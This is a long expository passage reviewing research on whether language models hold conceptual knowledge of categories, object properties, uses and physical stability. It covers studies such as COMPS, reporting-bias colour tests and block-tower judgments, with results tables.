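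The models did slightly better on invented words than on familiar animals. This is odd, because if they inferred what wugs can do from what robins can do, they should do no better on wugs. Of the items that models got wrong for the familiar animals, they got 41.3% right for the invented one, so some of the correct answers did not come from inheritance. With these items removed, the distractor still caused most of the drop in accuracy.

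The distractor affected larger models more when it was next to the conclusion, at least among the GPT-style models, which process text only from left to right. GPT-J scored about 24%, 26.2 points below chance, on items where it had gotten the basic fact right. The researchers also ran a smaller test on GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, with 1,200 pairs for each stage. The largest models scored about 91% on invented words without a distractor. With the distractor in between, all of them scored below chance, and neither training on code nor training to follow instructions fixed the problem.

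The choice of invented words did not cause this result. "Wug" appears in texts about child language, often as the name of a bird-like creature, so Misra and colleagues repeated the test with random strings such as "kifosa". The models made the same choice 80% of the time. Invented words can still have unwanted associations. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026), which tests how inheritance develops during training, notes that a program for generating such words produced "cokol", which is close to the Czech word for falcon. Its tests use invented properties as well as invented names.

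### Losing track of the animal

A model with no information about horses and dogs should score about 50% on these pairs. To score 24%, a model has to prefer the wrong animal consistently. Attributing the property to whichever animal the text mentioned last would produce this result. A model that used only this rule would score 100% with the distractor first and 0% with it in between. Averaged over both orders, which cancels out the effect of the rule, the 22 models score 53.2%. The models were therefore barely able to match each animal to its properties once the text mentioned two.

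The models may still have had the categories. GPT-J often correctly attributed hooves to horses rather than dogs, but then failed to keep track of which invented word stood for the horse. A person skimming a page might similarly mix up two new names. Misra and colleagues did not test people, and they say it is an open question whether people would resist the distractors. They also accept AI researcher Andrew Lampinen's objection that psychologists give their participants instructions and examples, while these models received neither.

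A conceptual world model should work for new cases, and two short sentences about a horse and a dog are an easy case. COMPS is good evidence that language models up to 2022 did not apply categories reliably, but weak evidence that they had no categories.

### Newer models and "all bears"

COMPS is still in use. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) lists it among the tests for models that learn from limited text. But nobody seems to have published COMPS scores for the largest models of 2025 and 2026, so the evidence about newer models comes from similar tests.

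In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (2024), Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra told models that one kind of thing has an invented property, for example that birds are "daxable". They then asked whether another kind has it and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Models did better with instruction training than without it. The probability of "Yes" also rose with the similarity between the two kinds. If the models relied only on category membership, similarity would make no difference, because a penguin is as much a bird as a robin is. Their answers therefore seem to depend partly on similarity.

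How consistently a model reasons about categories also depends on the language. *Towards Robust Knowledge Representations in Multilingual LLMs* (2024) measured how often models contradicted themselves by giving one answer for a kind and another for a member of that kind. Most models rarely did this in English but did it quite often in Hindi, which probably makes up little of their training text. A model that had a single account of kinds and could use it equally well in every language should not show this gap.

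Padmanabhan, Song and Misra (2026), in *Bears, all bears, and some bears*, repeated an experiment first done with children and adults. In 2002, the psychologist Susan Gelman and colleagues told participants that all bears, bears, or some bears have an invented property, and then asked about a particular bear. Participants aged four and over said that this bear had the property most often after "all bears", less often after "bears" and least often after "some bears". Sentences like "Bears have the property" are called generics, and they allow for exceptions. For example, "dogs are friendly" can be true even if some dogs are unfriendly.

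Before running the experiment, Padmanabhan and colleagues checked whether ten vision-language models could identify the animals and objects in pictures. They showed each model five pictures for each of 1,222 categories and asked four questions about each picture. The best model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answered all 20 questions correctly for 66.2% of the categories. It rejected a random wrong label in all five pictures for 97.5% of categories, but a wrong label similar to the correct one for only 77.5%. COMPS had found the same weakness in text. The researchers also tested whether the models understood "all" and "some", using questions about coloured blocks and other objects. Many of the models tended to answer "no" even when a property held for every object.

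Only two models, the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, passed both checks. The main experiment used 100 categories that both models had identified perfectly, with invented properties such as having "the T9 hormone". Both models followed the human order of "all bears", then "bears", then "some bears", whether the question was about a bear in a picture or, in text alone, about "my bear".

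Neither model could have remembered which bears have the T9 hormone, so they must have inferred the answer from the statement about the kind. Their answers also varied with how strongly each statement supports the inference, which COMPS did not measure. But the researchers had selected models and categories that passed the checks, and the questions included no second animal to confuse with the first. The result shows that some small models can apply inheritance in a human-like way, but not that they do so reliably.

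### Whether concepts agree across tasks

People can use the same concept in many ways. Someone who knows about turtles can list their features, judge whether a turtle is more like a lizard or a hammer, and rate how similar turtles are to snakes. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, tested whether the results of such tasks agree with one another. They used 30 concepts, half of them tools and half reptiles and amphibians, and three tasks:

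- listing features, and then checking which of the 30 things have each feature
- choosing which of two words is closer in meaning to a third
- rating the similarity of two things from 1 to 7.

The researchers turned the results of each task into a map on which similar things lie close together. They then calculated how much of the variation in distances on one map was explained by distances on the other.

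| Tasks compared | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Features and choices | 96% | 72% |
| Features and ratings | 84% | Less than 50% |
| Choices and ratings | 72% | Less than 50% |

For the human data, Dutch-speaking Belgians listed the features in the early 2000s, and Americans did the other tasks in 2022 and 2023. The human maps still agreed with one another more than GPT-3's did, although GPT-3's all came from the same model. Suresh and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may have no stable conceptual "core". They point to its design, in which the vector for each word depends on the surrounding text.

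Their own numbers support a narrower conclusion, that GPT-3 may have organised tools and reptiles in a largely human way but been bad at expressing similarity as a number. GPT-3's features and choices agreed at 72%, the same as people's choices and ratings. The map from GPT-3's features also explained between 78% and 89% of the variation in the human maps, about as much as the human maps explained of one another. GPT-3's similarity ratings were the outlier, explaining at most 51% of the variation in any human map. The researchers also note that they tested few concepts, and that asking some models to reason step by step brought their answers closer to people's, though no model became as consistent as people.

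Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared models' categories with people's without asking the models any questions. They took 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic psychology experiments, extracted the items' vectors from more than 40 models, and used a standard program to sort the vectors into clusters. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the match between these clusters and human categories averaged about 0.45 for the vectors that enter a model and about 0.55 for those in the best layer, so the models broadly agreed with people about which things belong together.

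Word2Vec and GloVe, much simpler systems that give each word one fixed vector based on the words around it, did about as well as many modern models at grouping words by category. But neither can read that a wug is a robin and work out what a wug can do. Word statistics are therefore enough to produce rough categories, and good clusters are only weak evidence that a model can use a category to make inferences.

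People also regard some members of a category as more typical than others, and consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. Shani and colleagues compared human typicality ratings with the similarity between each item's vector and its category's vector, such as those for "robin" and "bird". On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the correlation was 0.38 for BERT but below 0.15 for most GPT-style models. These figures come from vectors that the models have not yet processed in context. The correlations were even lower in the layers with the best clusters. However, the researchers did not ask the models to rate typicality, and they could not test closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude because outsiders cannot access their vectors.

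Shani and colleagues also argue that language models compress information more aggressively than people do, and lose nuance as a result. They score a set of categories *C* for items *X* with the formula

*L* = *I*(*X*; *C*) + β × *D*

where a lower *L* is more efficient. *I*(*X*; *C*) is the number of bits of information that an item's category gives about which item it is. For example, 1,024 items in 32 equal categories give 5 bits. *D* is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its category, and β sets how much this distance counts. The models' clusters always had a lower *L* than the human categories.

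Much of this difference may come from the method. The clustering program looks for groups with a small *D*, measured on the model's own vectors, while people did not form their categories to keep those distances small. The score also did not predict how well models do on a standard test of knowledge. The weak correlations with typicality are better evidence of a difference between models and people.

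### What training on images adds

Language models might lack good categories because they learn about things only from text. Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, compared seven language models with vision-language models built from them. All the test questions were in text, so the vision-language models had no pictures to help them.

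Qin and colleagues first asked the models directly about 276 category relations, such as whether a cat is an animal. A model had to accept the true relation and reject four false ones, such as a cat being a vehicle, so guessing would succeed only about 3% of the time. Most of the models did well, and in all but one pair, training on images made little difference. The two models in each pair also had nearly identical internal arrangements of concepts.

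The second test required the models to use the same relations. Each model read a description of a scene and then answered a question about a broader category. For example, a model might read about a dog on a yellow surfboard and then say whether the scene contains any mammals. The full test had 148,020 questions. In six of the seven pairs, the vision-language model did better. Most vision-language models did little better than chance without the descriptions, so they had not simply memorised the answers.

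Two models can thus have much the same knowledge of categories but differ in how well they apply it. This makes a wrong answer about mammals weaker evidence that a model lacks the category. It is less clear that pictures caused the improvement. The vision-language models were better at questions about categories whose members look alike, which suggests that pictures helped, but Qin and colleagues acknowledge having no causal evidence. In one of the two pairs with the largest gains, only the vision-language model had instruction training, which could explain part of that gain.

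### Recognising birds without the label "bird"

Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*, tested whether a language model that learned a category only from text can apply it to pictures. They connected DINOv2, an image encoder trained on pictures without words or labels, to a Qwen3 language model trained on text. To connect them, they used a projector, a small network that converts the encoder's output into vectors the language model can take as input. They trained only the projector and left the encoder and the language model unchanged.

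The training questions asked about 1,216 narrow categories, including crows, cardinals and parrots, in forms such as "Is there a koala in this image?" In the strictest version of the experiment, these questions contained none of the 53 broader terms, such as "bird" or "animal". The researchers then showed the system new pictures and asked about the broader categories. If it recognised a bird, the knowledge that crows and parrots are birds must have come from the language model, because no other part of the system had been trained on the word "bird".

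A system could also pass by following a rule such as "if it is a crow, it is a bird", whatever the pictures looked like. To test for this, Xu and colleagues trained other versions with the wrong labels. One version had labels shuffled within each broader category, so "crow" might be the label for pictures of penguins. Another had labels shuffled across categories, so "crow" might be the label for kayaks and "cardinal" for hummus. In both versions, the language model still treated "crow" as a kind of bird.

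The measure was macro F1, the average of one score for the "yes" answers and one for the "no" answers. Each score combines the accuracy and completeness of those answers. A perfect system scores 100, and random guessing scores about 50. The largest language model, with 8 billion parameters, scored as follows.

| Labels during training | Score on broader categories |
|---|---|
| Correct | 78.4 |
| Shuffled within broader categories | 79.8 |
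| Shuffled across broader categories | 50.0 |
| No system, always giving the more common answer | 39.2 |

Smaller Qwen3 models showed the same pattern. When the researchers replaced a language model's trained vectors with random ones, the system still learned the narrow categories, but its score on the broader ones stayed close to chance. So training on text had given the language models categories that also worked for pictures, even though nobody had shown them a picture labeled "bird". This is stronger evidence than the clusters in *From Tokens to Thoughts* that a model has a category, because the system had to use the category to answer a question about something new.

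The test with shuffled labels showed that the category carried over only when the pictures under it resembled one another. If the language model had simply applied the rule about crows, it would have called the kayaks birds too. The pictures may not even have needed to look like birds. In a small follow-up, Xu and colleagues swapped the labels of whole categories, for example by pairing the names of birds with pictures of school supplies. The score was 51.5 with swapped labels and 57.5 with correct ones, against a baseline of 34.7. The difference between swapped and correct labels was not statistically significant, but with only five pairs of categories, the follow-up could have missed a real difference.

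Critics such as Marcus, who want models to have general rules that apply to any case, could point to the kayaks as a failure. But Xu and colleagues did not test whether people do better, and people also expect the members of a category to have something in common. The projector may also be a cause of the failure. When the pictures labelled as birds have nothing in common, it might learn to produce a signal that gets a "yes" to the question about crows but conveys nothing else about crows to the language model. The language model could then have the category "bird" but no way to tell that it applies.

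## Properties, parts and uses of everyday objects

Only some facts about an object can be inferred from its category. Knowing that bananas are fruit, for example, is not enough to work out that they are yellow or that one can hold a book open. A language model has to learn such facts from text, which is a distorted record of them.

### Reporting bias

Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, used "reporting bias" to mean the gap between how common things are and how often people write about them. In about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, the word "murdered" occurred 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. Writers mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, although a motorcycle in the United States was about 650 times as likely as a plane to crash per mile. A program that extracted general facts from text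 found more than 900,000 passages implying that people have eyes and 1,568 implying that they have spleens.

People leave out the obvious and, as Gordon and Van Durme point out, write about what interests them. Some knowledge, such as the fact that an object can't be in two places at once, hardly appears in writing because everybody acquires it before learning to read.

Suppose 95% of bananas are yellow and 5% are green, and writers mention the colour of 1% of the yellow ones and 20% of the green ones, because a green banana is more worth remarking on. They would then describe slightly more bananas as green than as yellow, even though most bananas are yellow.

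| | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|
| Bananas, out of 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 |
| Share whose colour writers mention | 1% | 20% |
| Mentions in text | 95 | 100 |

Suppose writers mention the colour of 1% of yellow bananas and 20% of green ones. If there are 9,500 yellow bananas and 500 green ones, the text will contain 95 mentions of yellow and 100 of green, so green bananas will make up 51% of the mentions. More text of the same kind would not correct this proportion, because ten times as many bananas would produce 950 mentions of yellow and 1,000 of green. But a reader who knew how often writers mention each colour could recover the true numbers by dividing 95 by 0.01 and 100 by 0.20.

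People often leave out what is usual, but text contains clues that can help correct for this. Gordon and Van Durme note that "The tree had no branches" is worth writing only if trees usually have them, and that "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break. A system that only counted words would miss these clues. If people write "green banana" more often than "yellow banana", a good text predictor should prefer "green" immediately before "banana", but it should not prefer "green" after "Most bananas are".

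### Tests with colours

In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) gave RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, a sentence about the colour most bananas are commonly known to have. The model ranked "green" first, ahead of "yellow".

Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, had already tested for the bias systematically. In a large collection of scanned books, "green banana" appeared about 4.3 times as often as "yellow banana". The researchers asked online workers how often each of 521 objects appears in each of 11 colours, then compared these ratings with phrase counts from the books and with the predictions of 14 models trained only on text, from the GPT-2, RoBERTa and ALBERT families.

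As expected, the books' writers named a colour less often for objects that have one typical colour, such as carrots (5.6% of mentions), than for objects that come in any colour, such as shirts (20.3%). For single-colour objects, the models' colour rankings agreed more with the books (63.0, where 100 is perfect agreement) than with people (40.1). Paik and colleagues concluded that training on text alone limits what a model can understand.

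Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, compared the real frequency of human actions with the scores that BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 gave them. For some common actions, such as blinking and eating, the models' scores were closer to the real frequencies than word counts from text were. But the models overestimated rare events such as dying even more than word counts did, and their estimates were worse overall. The errors also reflected the training text. BERT, whose training text included Wikipedia with its many biographies of dead people, overestimated dying, while RoBERTa, trained on web pages, overestimated being murdered or arrested.

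In their experiment on outcomes, the results depended heavily on the sampling method. The largest GPT-2 model was given a story in which a man turns on a faucet and asked to continue it. With one method, it wrote that water gushed out of the sink, and with another, that the man's blood sprayed everywhere.

Liu and colleagues repeated the colour test on much larger models. They used a single prompt for every object, whereas Paik and colleagues had favoured the older models by trying several prompts and keeping the best result for each object. The table shows how often models named the right colour for single-colour objects after five worked examples. The sizes for GPT-3 are third-party estimates.

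| Source of the answer | Parameters | Right colour |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts from books | – | 43.9% |
| GPT-3 | 350 million | 19.7% |
| GPT-3 | 1.3 billion | 32.3% |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 53.5% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 82.3% |
| PaLM (Google) | 8 billion | 53.0% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 73.2% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 80.8% |

Even these scores may be too low. Liu and colleagues examined ten errors by the largest PaLM model and found only one clear mistake, a red picnic basket. The others seemed to come from ambiguous questions or the test's design. As the GPT-3 models got larger, they also agreed more with people, while their agreement with the books levelled off and then fell slightly. The worked examples helped. Without them, the largest GPT-3 model scored 71.2% and the largest PaLM model only 53.0%.

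It is not clear how the large models corrected the bias. Liu and colleagues suggest that they may have remembered longer passages that describe an object's usual colour, or learned that writers rarely use "most" with unusual colours. Either way, the text contained enough information to work out most of the colours, and the smaller models failed to extract it. Reporting bias therefore explains many of the older models' mistakes, but defenders of newer models can't assume that it explains those models' mistakes too.

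### What captions leave out

A larger model can't learn information that is almost absent from its training data. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, studied the captions used to train vision-language models. People who caption a photo of a dog and a cat rarely mention which animal is on the left, and have no reason to mention that there are no parrots. The researchers estimated that in LAION, a collection of about two billion web captions, 0.1% of captions describe where things are relative to one another and 0.1% describe something as absent or untrue.

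In tests of CLIP-type models, which match pictures with captions, those trained on English captions scored between 26% and 31% at identifying whether one object was on, under, left of or right of another. Guessing would score 25%, and larger models did no better. On captions containing "not", they scored about 12%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because they tended to ignore the word.

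Colour may be easier for a model to learn than a relation like "before", because black looks much the same on shoes as on a horse, while "before a game" and "before an exam" describe scenes with little in common. A model can therefore learn "black" from one set of objects and apply it to another.

Developers can partly fill the gaps. When Kamath and colleagues asked people to caption 100 pictures and mention what was absent, 52 captions did so, compared with 2 when people followed an older dataset's instructions. Extra training on data rich in counting raised one model's counting score from 49.8% to 54.4%, while the same amount of ordinary data raised it only to 50.7%. Several models from 2024, including Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored above 95% on the positions of objects, but the best score on "not" was 64.7%, compared with 100% for people. The developers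 of these models have not published the training data, so outsiders cannot tell whether size or better captions led to the high scores.

### How parts fit together

Anyone who knows what an egg is knows that the shell surrounds the yolk. Gu, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022), in *Do language models have coherent mental models of everyday things?*, tested this kind of knowledge for 100 things, including eggs, trees, flashlights and pianos. Three people drew a diagram of each thing, showing which parts are inside, above or connected to others. The researchers turned the diagrams into 11,720 true-or-false statements and asked GPT-3 and Macaw, a smaller model specialised in answering questions, whether each was true.

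They also counted contradictions, which requires no answer key. If a model accepts that the shell surrounds the yolk, it should reject the claim that the yolk surrounds the shell. If it accepts that the trunk is above the roots, it should accept that the roots are below the trunk.

| | GPT-3 | Macaw |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 53.8% | 59.5% |
| Contradictions, out of all the chances for one | 42.8% | 19.2% |
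| Accepting both orders of a one-way relation, such as "surrounds" | 23.0% | 65.0% |
| Accepting only one order of a two-way relation, such as "next to" | 66.4% | 30.0% |

Always answering "true" would have been right 59% of the time, so neither model showed much knowledge by this measure. GPT-3 accepted 12.6% of all statements. If it had done so at random, it would have accepted both orders of a one-way relation in at most about 13% of cases, but Gu and colleagues found that it did so in 23%. Macaw accepted 57.8% of statements and also accepted both orders more often than random answers would. These contradictions suggest that both models registered that "yolk", "shell" and "surrounds" belong together, but often not which part surrounds which.

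Reporting bias may also have contributed. Both models did better on "part of", a relation people often mention in writing, than on relations such as "above" and "behind", which people tend to leave out.

Gu and colleagues then removed the contradictions without giving the models any facts about eggs or trees. They recorded how confident a model was in each statement and used a separate program to search for the set of answers that matched these confidences as closely as possible without breaking any rule. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.9 to "the shell surrounds the yolk" and 0.6 to "the yolk surrounds the shell". Both would count as true if judged separately, but the program would keep only the first.

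This raised accuracy to 70.3% for GPT-3 and 79.3% for Macaw, so the models' probabilities contained much more correct information about parts than their separate answers showed. But the researchers had to supply the rule that two things can't surround each other, which a conceptual model of the world should already include. The result fits a system that has many correct pieces of knowledge but does not reliably combine them.

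### Size and weight

In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, Lacker asked GPT-3 whether a toaster or a pencil is heavier, and it chose the pencil. People rarely write such comparisons, but they often imply them. A story in which someone walks into a house implies that the house is bigger than the person, and anything that fits in a drawer is smaller than the drawer. A model could combine many such clues to estimate the sizes of things that no writer has compared.

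A single wrong answer to a two-option question is weak evidence, since guessing would produce it half the time. In *POSQA*, Shu, Han and colleagues (2023) asked language models many questions about the relative sizes of objects. Even the largest models they tested did poorly when the prompt contained no worked examples, and the form of the question could mislead them. The models' knowledge of sizes was evidently too weak to give reliable answers when the wording changed, though this does not show that they had none.

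### From properties to uses

An affordance is a use that an object's physical properties make possible. Because properties and uses are closely linked, a reader who learns that a woman plugged in her robot can infer that it runs on electricity, and one who learns that an object shattered can infer that it was rigid. In *Do Neural Language Representations Learn Physical Commonsense?*, Forbes, Holtzman and Choi (2019) tested whether models could make such inferences.

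They collected judgments about which of 50 properties and which actions suit the objects in 220 photographs. They then trained BERT and three older systems to decide whether a pair such as "boots" and "wear" fits together, and tested them on kinds of object not in the training set. The scores below are F1 scores for the "yes" answers, where 1 is perfect. The first pair of columns shows scores for all the decisions pooled together, and the second shows the average of the separate scores for each object or use.

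| Link tested | BERT, pooled | Person, pooled | BERT, averaged | Person, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects and properties | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Objects and uses | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Uses and properties | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.65 |

BERT matched people fairly well at linking objects to their properties and to their uses, but by the averaged score it fell far behind at linking properties to uses. Forbes and colleagues explain that people often write an object's name near its properties or its uses, but seldom write about how the two are connected. They also found that BERT did no better on common words than on rare ones, and concluded that "only new designs—not more data" would let models learn this skill.

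There was little evidence for this forecast. By the pooled score, BERT almost matched the person, a single expert who judged 50 examples. The frequency of individual words is also weak evidence of what would happen if the whole model and its training text became hundreds of times larger.

*A one-question Turing test for GPT-3* (Crowley and rosiecam, 2022) tests the same link informally, with a question invented for a text-message scammer: what food would you use to prop a book open, and why? A banana is a very good answer because it is heavy enough to hold the pages, too thin to cover all the text and too curved to roll away, and its skin keeps the book clean. Few people will have written about this, so a model would have to work out the answer from the properties of bananas and books.

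GPT-3 often chose a banana but rarely gave a good reason. It explained one choice by saying the banana was very brown. Elsewhere it proposed ravioli, mayonnaise and cinnamon. Bananas are common in jokes, so the choice alone was poor evidence of reasoning.

A reader called jared then asked GPT-3 a slightly different question, about which fruit one would use and "why would that work". This time it answered that the curved shape of a banana would hold the pages open. The original question sounded like a party game, so a silly reply was a likely continuation, whereas jared's called for a mechanism. But his question also mentioned fruit, which made a banana a more likely answer, and one good answer may be luck. Another reader got less convincing answers from a GPT-3 model, which recommended bread because it could bear the weight of the book, and then an apple or a pear for the same reason. The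 model had apparently treated the problem as holding the book up rather than holding it open.

Glenberg and Robertson (2000) showed that people distinguish unfamiliar uses that an object allows from unfamiliar uses that it doesn't, while the computer models of language at that time did not. *Distributional Semantics Still Can't Account for Affordances* (Jones, Chang and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with newer models. Only GPT-3 was sensitive to the difference, and it accounted for about a third of the difference's effect on people's judgments of which sentences were sensible.

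Glenberg and Jones described some of GPT-3's failures in The Conversation. It picked a stone over a paper map for fanning barbecue coals, a hairpin over a warm thermos for smoothing a skirt, and a hamburger bun over a paper wrapper for covering one's hair. GPT-4 got all three right, but it wrongly picked a cup over a lightbulb for holding water when both had the bottom cut off. Glenberg and Jones argue that understanding such uses the way people do requires a humanlike body and purposes.

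Their argument explains the error about the skirt better than the error about the cup. A person knows from experience how cloth responds to a warm, smooth surface, but seeing that a tube with no bottom can't hold water takes only simple geometry. Text supplies everything needed for that inference, so neither reporting bias nor the lack of a body explains the mistake. Still, one answer to one wording is weak evidence about whether a model can reason about uses. GPT-4's success with the three older questions is also weak evidence that it had learned to do so, because those questions had been in print for years.

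### What makes something a mop

Stronger evidence of progress comes from an experiment on the words "mop", "pencil" and "whistle". Psychologists have proposed that people understand such words through a simple causal theory, in which the reason someone made an object affects its physical structure, a user's goal affects what the user does with it, and the structure and the action together determine what happens.

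This theory predicts which changes matter most. Suppose Jane ties thick cloth to a stick to make something for wiping up water, and John later presses the cloth against a spill. Replacing the cloth with plastic bags should greatly affect whether the object works as a mop. Learning that Jane had made it for another reason should matter little, because the reader already knows what it is made of. John's action should also matter more than his goal. Chaigneau and colleagues found in 2004 that people's answers mostly follow this pattern.

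In *Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in GPT-3 and -4*, Musker and Pavlick (2023) gave the same stories to both models. They asked the models whether the object would produce the intended result, whether the story illustrated the object's function, and whether the object's name was appropriate. For each question, the theory predicts that the object's structure should matter more than the maker's reason for making it, and that the action should matter more than the goal.

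GPT-3 matched three of these six predictions when it answered on a scale from 1 to 7, and four when it answered yes or no. Its answers still correlated with people's at up to 0.81, so a model's answers can correlate fairly highly with people's without showing the predicted pattern. GPT-4's answers correlated with people's at 0.88 in the yes-or-no version and 0.92 on the scale, and they closely reproduced the human pattern.

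GPT-4 also reproduced a detail that the theory does not predict. People's judgments about names differ from their judgments about results because structure matters especially to names. A bowl used as a spoon is still a bowl, but a flattened bowl may not be. GPT-4 drew a similar distinction, while GPT-3 answered all three questions in nearly the same way. GPT-3 had passed a check that it could use the three words competently, so using a word well did not guarantee this kind of causal knowledge.

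Musker and Pavlick hesitate to conclude that GPT-4 processes these stories as people do. They tested only three objects, and a published experiment may have been in GPT-4's training text. Even so, the result counts against the forecast by Forbes and colleagues, because GPT-4 is a transformer like BERT and it connected an object's structure with its use. OpenAI also trained GPT-4 on pictures and human feedback, so more text may not have been the only cause of the improvement.

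### What language alone can teach

If models learned about objects only from text, their knowledge should be weakest where it depends on the senses and the body. Qihui Xu, Yingying Peng and colleagues (2025, *Nature Human Behaviour*) tested this using about 4,400 words that people had rated on many scales. Some scales, such as pleasantness, have little to do with the senses. Others measure how strongly people experience a thing through sight, smell or touch, or through actions of the hands or feet. The researchers asked language models for the same ratings and compared them with people's.

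The models' ratings were most similar to people's on scales unrelated to the senses, less similar on sensory scales and least similar on scales about bodily action. Models also trained on pictures were closer to people on scales related to vision. This supports the view that text conveys some parts of a concept better than others. However, asking a model to rate how much people use their feet with a football does not test whether it can infer what will happen when someone kicks the ball.

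Another way to find out what language can convey about appearance is to study people who have been blind from birth. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (2019), Kim, Elli and Bedny asked 20 blind people and two groups of sighted people to compare animals by size, shape, skin texture and colour. The blind and sighted people agreed substantially on everything except colour.

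The pattern of disagreements suggested that the blind participants had inferred many features of an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. This property inheritance let them fill in much of what nobody had told them, but it works poorly for colour, which often differs between closely related animals. If they had instead relied on remembering what others told them, they should have known most about colour, because sighted people found it the easiest feature to describe.

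In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), Kim and colleagues found that blind adults were less likely than sighted adults to give "yellow" as the colour of a banana. Yet both groups judged that two bananas are more likely to have the same colour than two cars are, and gave similar explanations. The blind adults knew less about arbitrary facts such as a banana's colour, but they understood why some kinds of things have a consistent colour and others do not.

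Getting a banana's colour wrong is therefore poor evidence that someone lacks the concept of a banana, and the same should hold for a language model. GPT-3's contradictions about which part surrounds which are more serious, because they concern how pieces of knowledge fit together, and the blind adults had learned this well. But the comparison can't show that text alone is enough to learn it, because blind people also peel bananas, ride in cars and ask questions when something puzzles them.

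## Stacking objects and rearranging blocks

"Stacking blocks" can mean judging whether a pile of objects will stand, which depends on their shapes, weights and positions, or planning moves that rearrange blocks under stated rules. A short search program can plan the moves without any information about balance, and a child can build a good tower without being able to follow a page of formal rules. Language models have improved much faster at planning moves than at judging towers.

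### When a pile stands

An object's centre of mass is its balance point, which for a uniform block is the middle. A tower with one block on each level stands if, at every level, the combined centre of mass of all the blocks above lies over the area where they rest on the block beneath. For two blocks with masses *m*₁ and *m*₂, whose centres are at horizontal positions *x*₁ and *x*₂, the combined centre of mass is at

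*x* = (*m*₁*x*₁ + *m*₂*x*₂) / (*m*₁ + *m*₂)

Suppose three identical blocks are 10 cm wide, and each sits 4 cm to the right of the one below it.

| Block | Left edge | Centre | Right edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 8 cm | 13 cm | 18 cm |
| Middle | 4 cm | 9 cm | 14 cm |
| Bottom | 0 cm | 5 cm | 10 cm |

The top block's centre, at 13 cm, is over the middle block, which extends to 14 cm. The middle block's centre, at 9 cm, is over the bottom block, which extends to 10 cm. But the top and middle blocks together have their centre of mass at (9 + 13) / 2 = 11 cm, past the edge of the bottom block, so they fall. If the top block were 8 cm further to the left, the combined centre of mass would be at 7 cm and the tower would stand.

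Judging reliably whether a tower will stand therefore requires seeing small offsets accurately and combining them, not just checking each pair of neighbouring blocks. Simpler cues, such as how tall or crooked the tower looks, often but not always give the right answer.

### The book, the eggs and the nail

In 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper about an early version of GPT-4. They asked the model how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail stably. GPT-4 recommended arranging the eggs on the book in three rows and laying the laptop on top of them, according to Deccan Herald's *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*, a reprint of a New York Times article. GPT-4's predecessor had suggested that the eggs could balance on the nail, according to ETCentric's *Microsoft Study*.

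GPT-4's plan makes physical sense. A laptop resting on a single egg touches it at one point, so it balances only if its centre of mass is exactly above that point. With nine eggs in a grid, the centre of mass can be anywhere inside the area the outer eggs enclose. GPT-4 also wrote that the laptop's screen should face down and its keyboard up, as they do when a closed laptop lies flat.

The details of GPT-4's plan are less convincing. It leaves space between the eggs, which gives them room to roll. It also puts the bottle on the laptop, with the explanation that the bottle's cylindrical shape would reduce the contact area, according to Fox Business' *Microsoft researchers say GPT-4 shows 'sparks' of human-level performance*. A smaller contact area is a poor reason to expect a stable stack because it makes a bottle easier to tip over.

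Critics also objected to the method. In the article that Deccan Herald reprinted, Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University pointed out that the paper called its own approach subjective and informal. Microsoft had used a version of GPT-4 that was not public, so outside researchers could not repeat the test. A collection of striking examples also does not show how often a model would fail on similar puzzles.

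The puzzle became less useful as a test once its answer had been published. Axios' *Where AI evolves from here* (2023) described the puzzle in May, and in July TechHQ's *Intelligence test* (2023) tried it on other chatbots. GPT-3.5 suggested placing the eggs on the nail one by one, and a chatbot based on Meta's LLaMA suggested putting all nine eggs inside the book. Google's Bard gave almost the same answer as GPT-4, including the three-by-three grid, but TechHQ notes that Bard may have learned it from Microsoft's paper. GPT-4 presumably had no published answer to copy, so its success is better evidence than Bard's, though it is only one success.

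### Block towers in pictures

Pictures of towers make a better test because researchers can use many of them and check each answer. *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models* (Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues, 2025) tested vision-language models on 100 photographs of real towers made of two to four wooden blocks. The models named the background colour almost perfectly, but only GPT-4V (the version of GPT-4 that accepts images) and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus were also good at listing the colours of the blocks from top to bottom.

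When the researchers asked whether each tower was stable, GPT-4V and Claude 3 Opus did slightly better than chance, and the other models did no better than guessing. Guessing would do as well as GPT-4V about 3% of the time and as well as Claude 3 Opus about 8% of the time. People were right only 65.6% of the time. A single photograph can hide how the blocks line up, so a small child might make the same mistakes.

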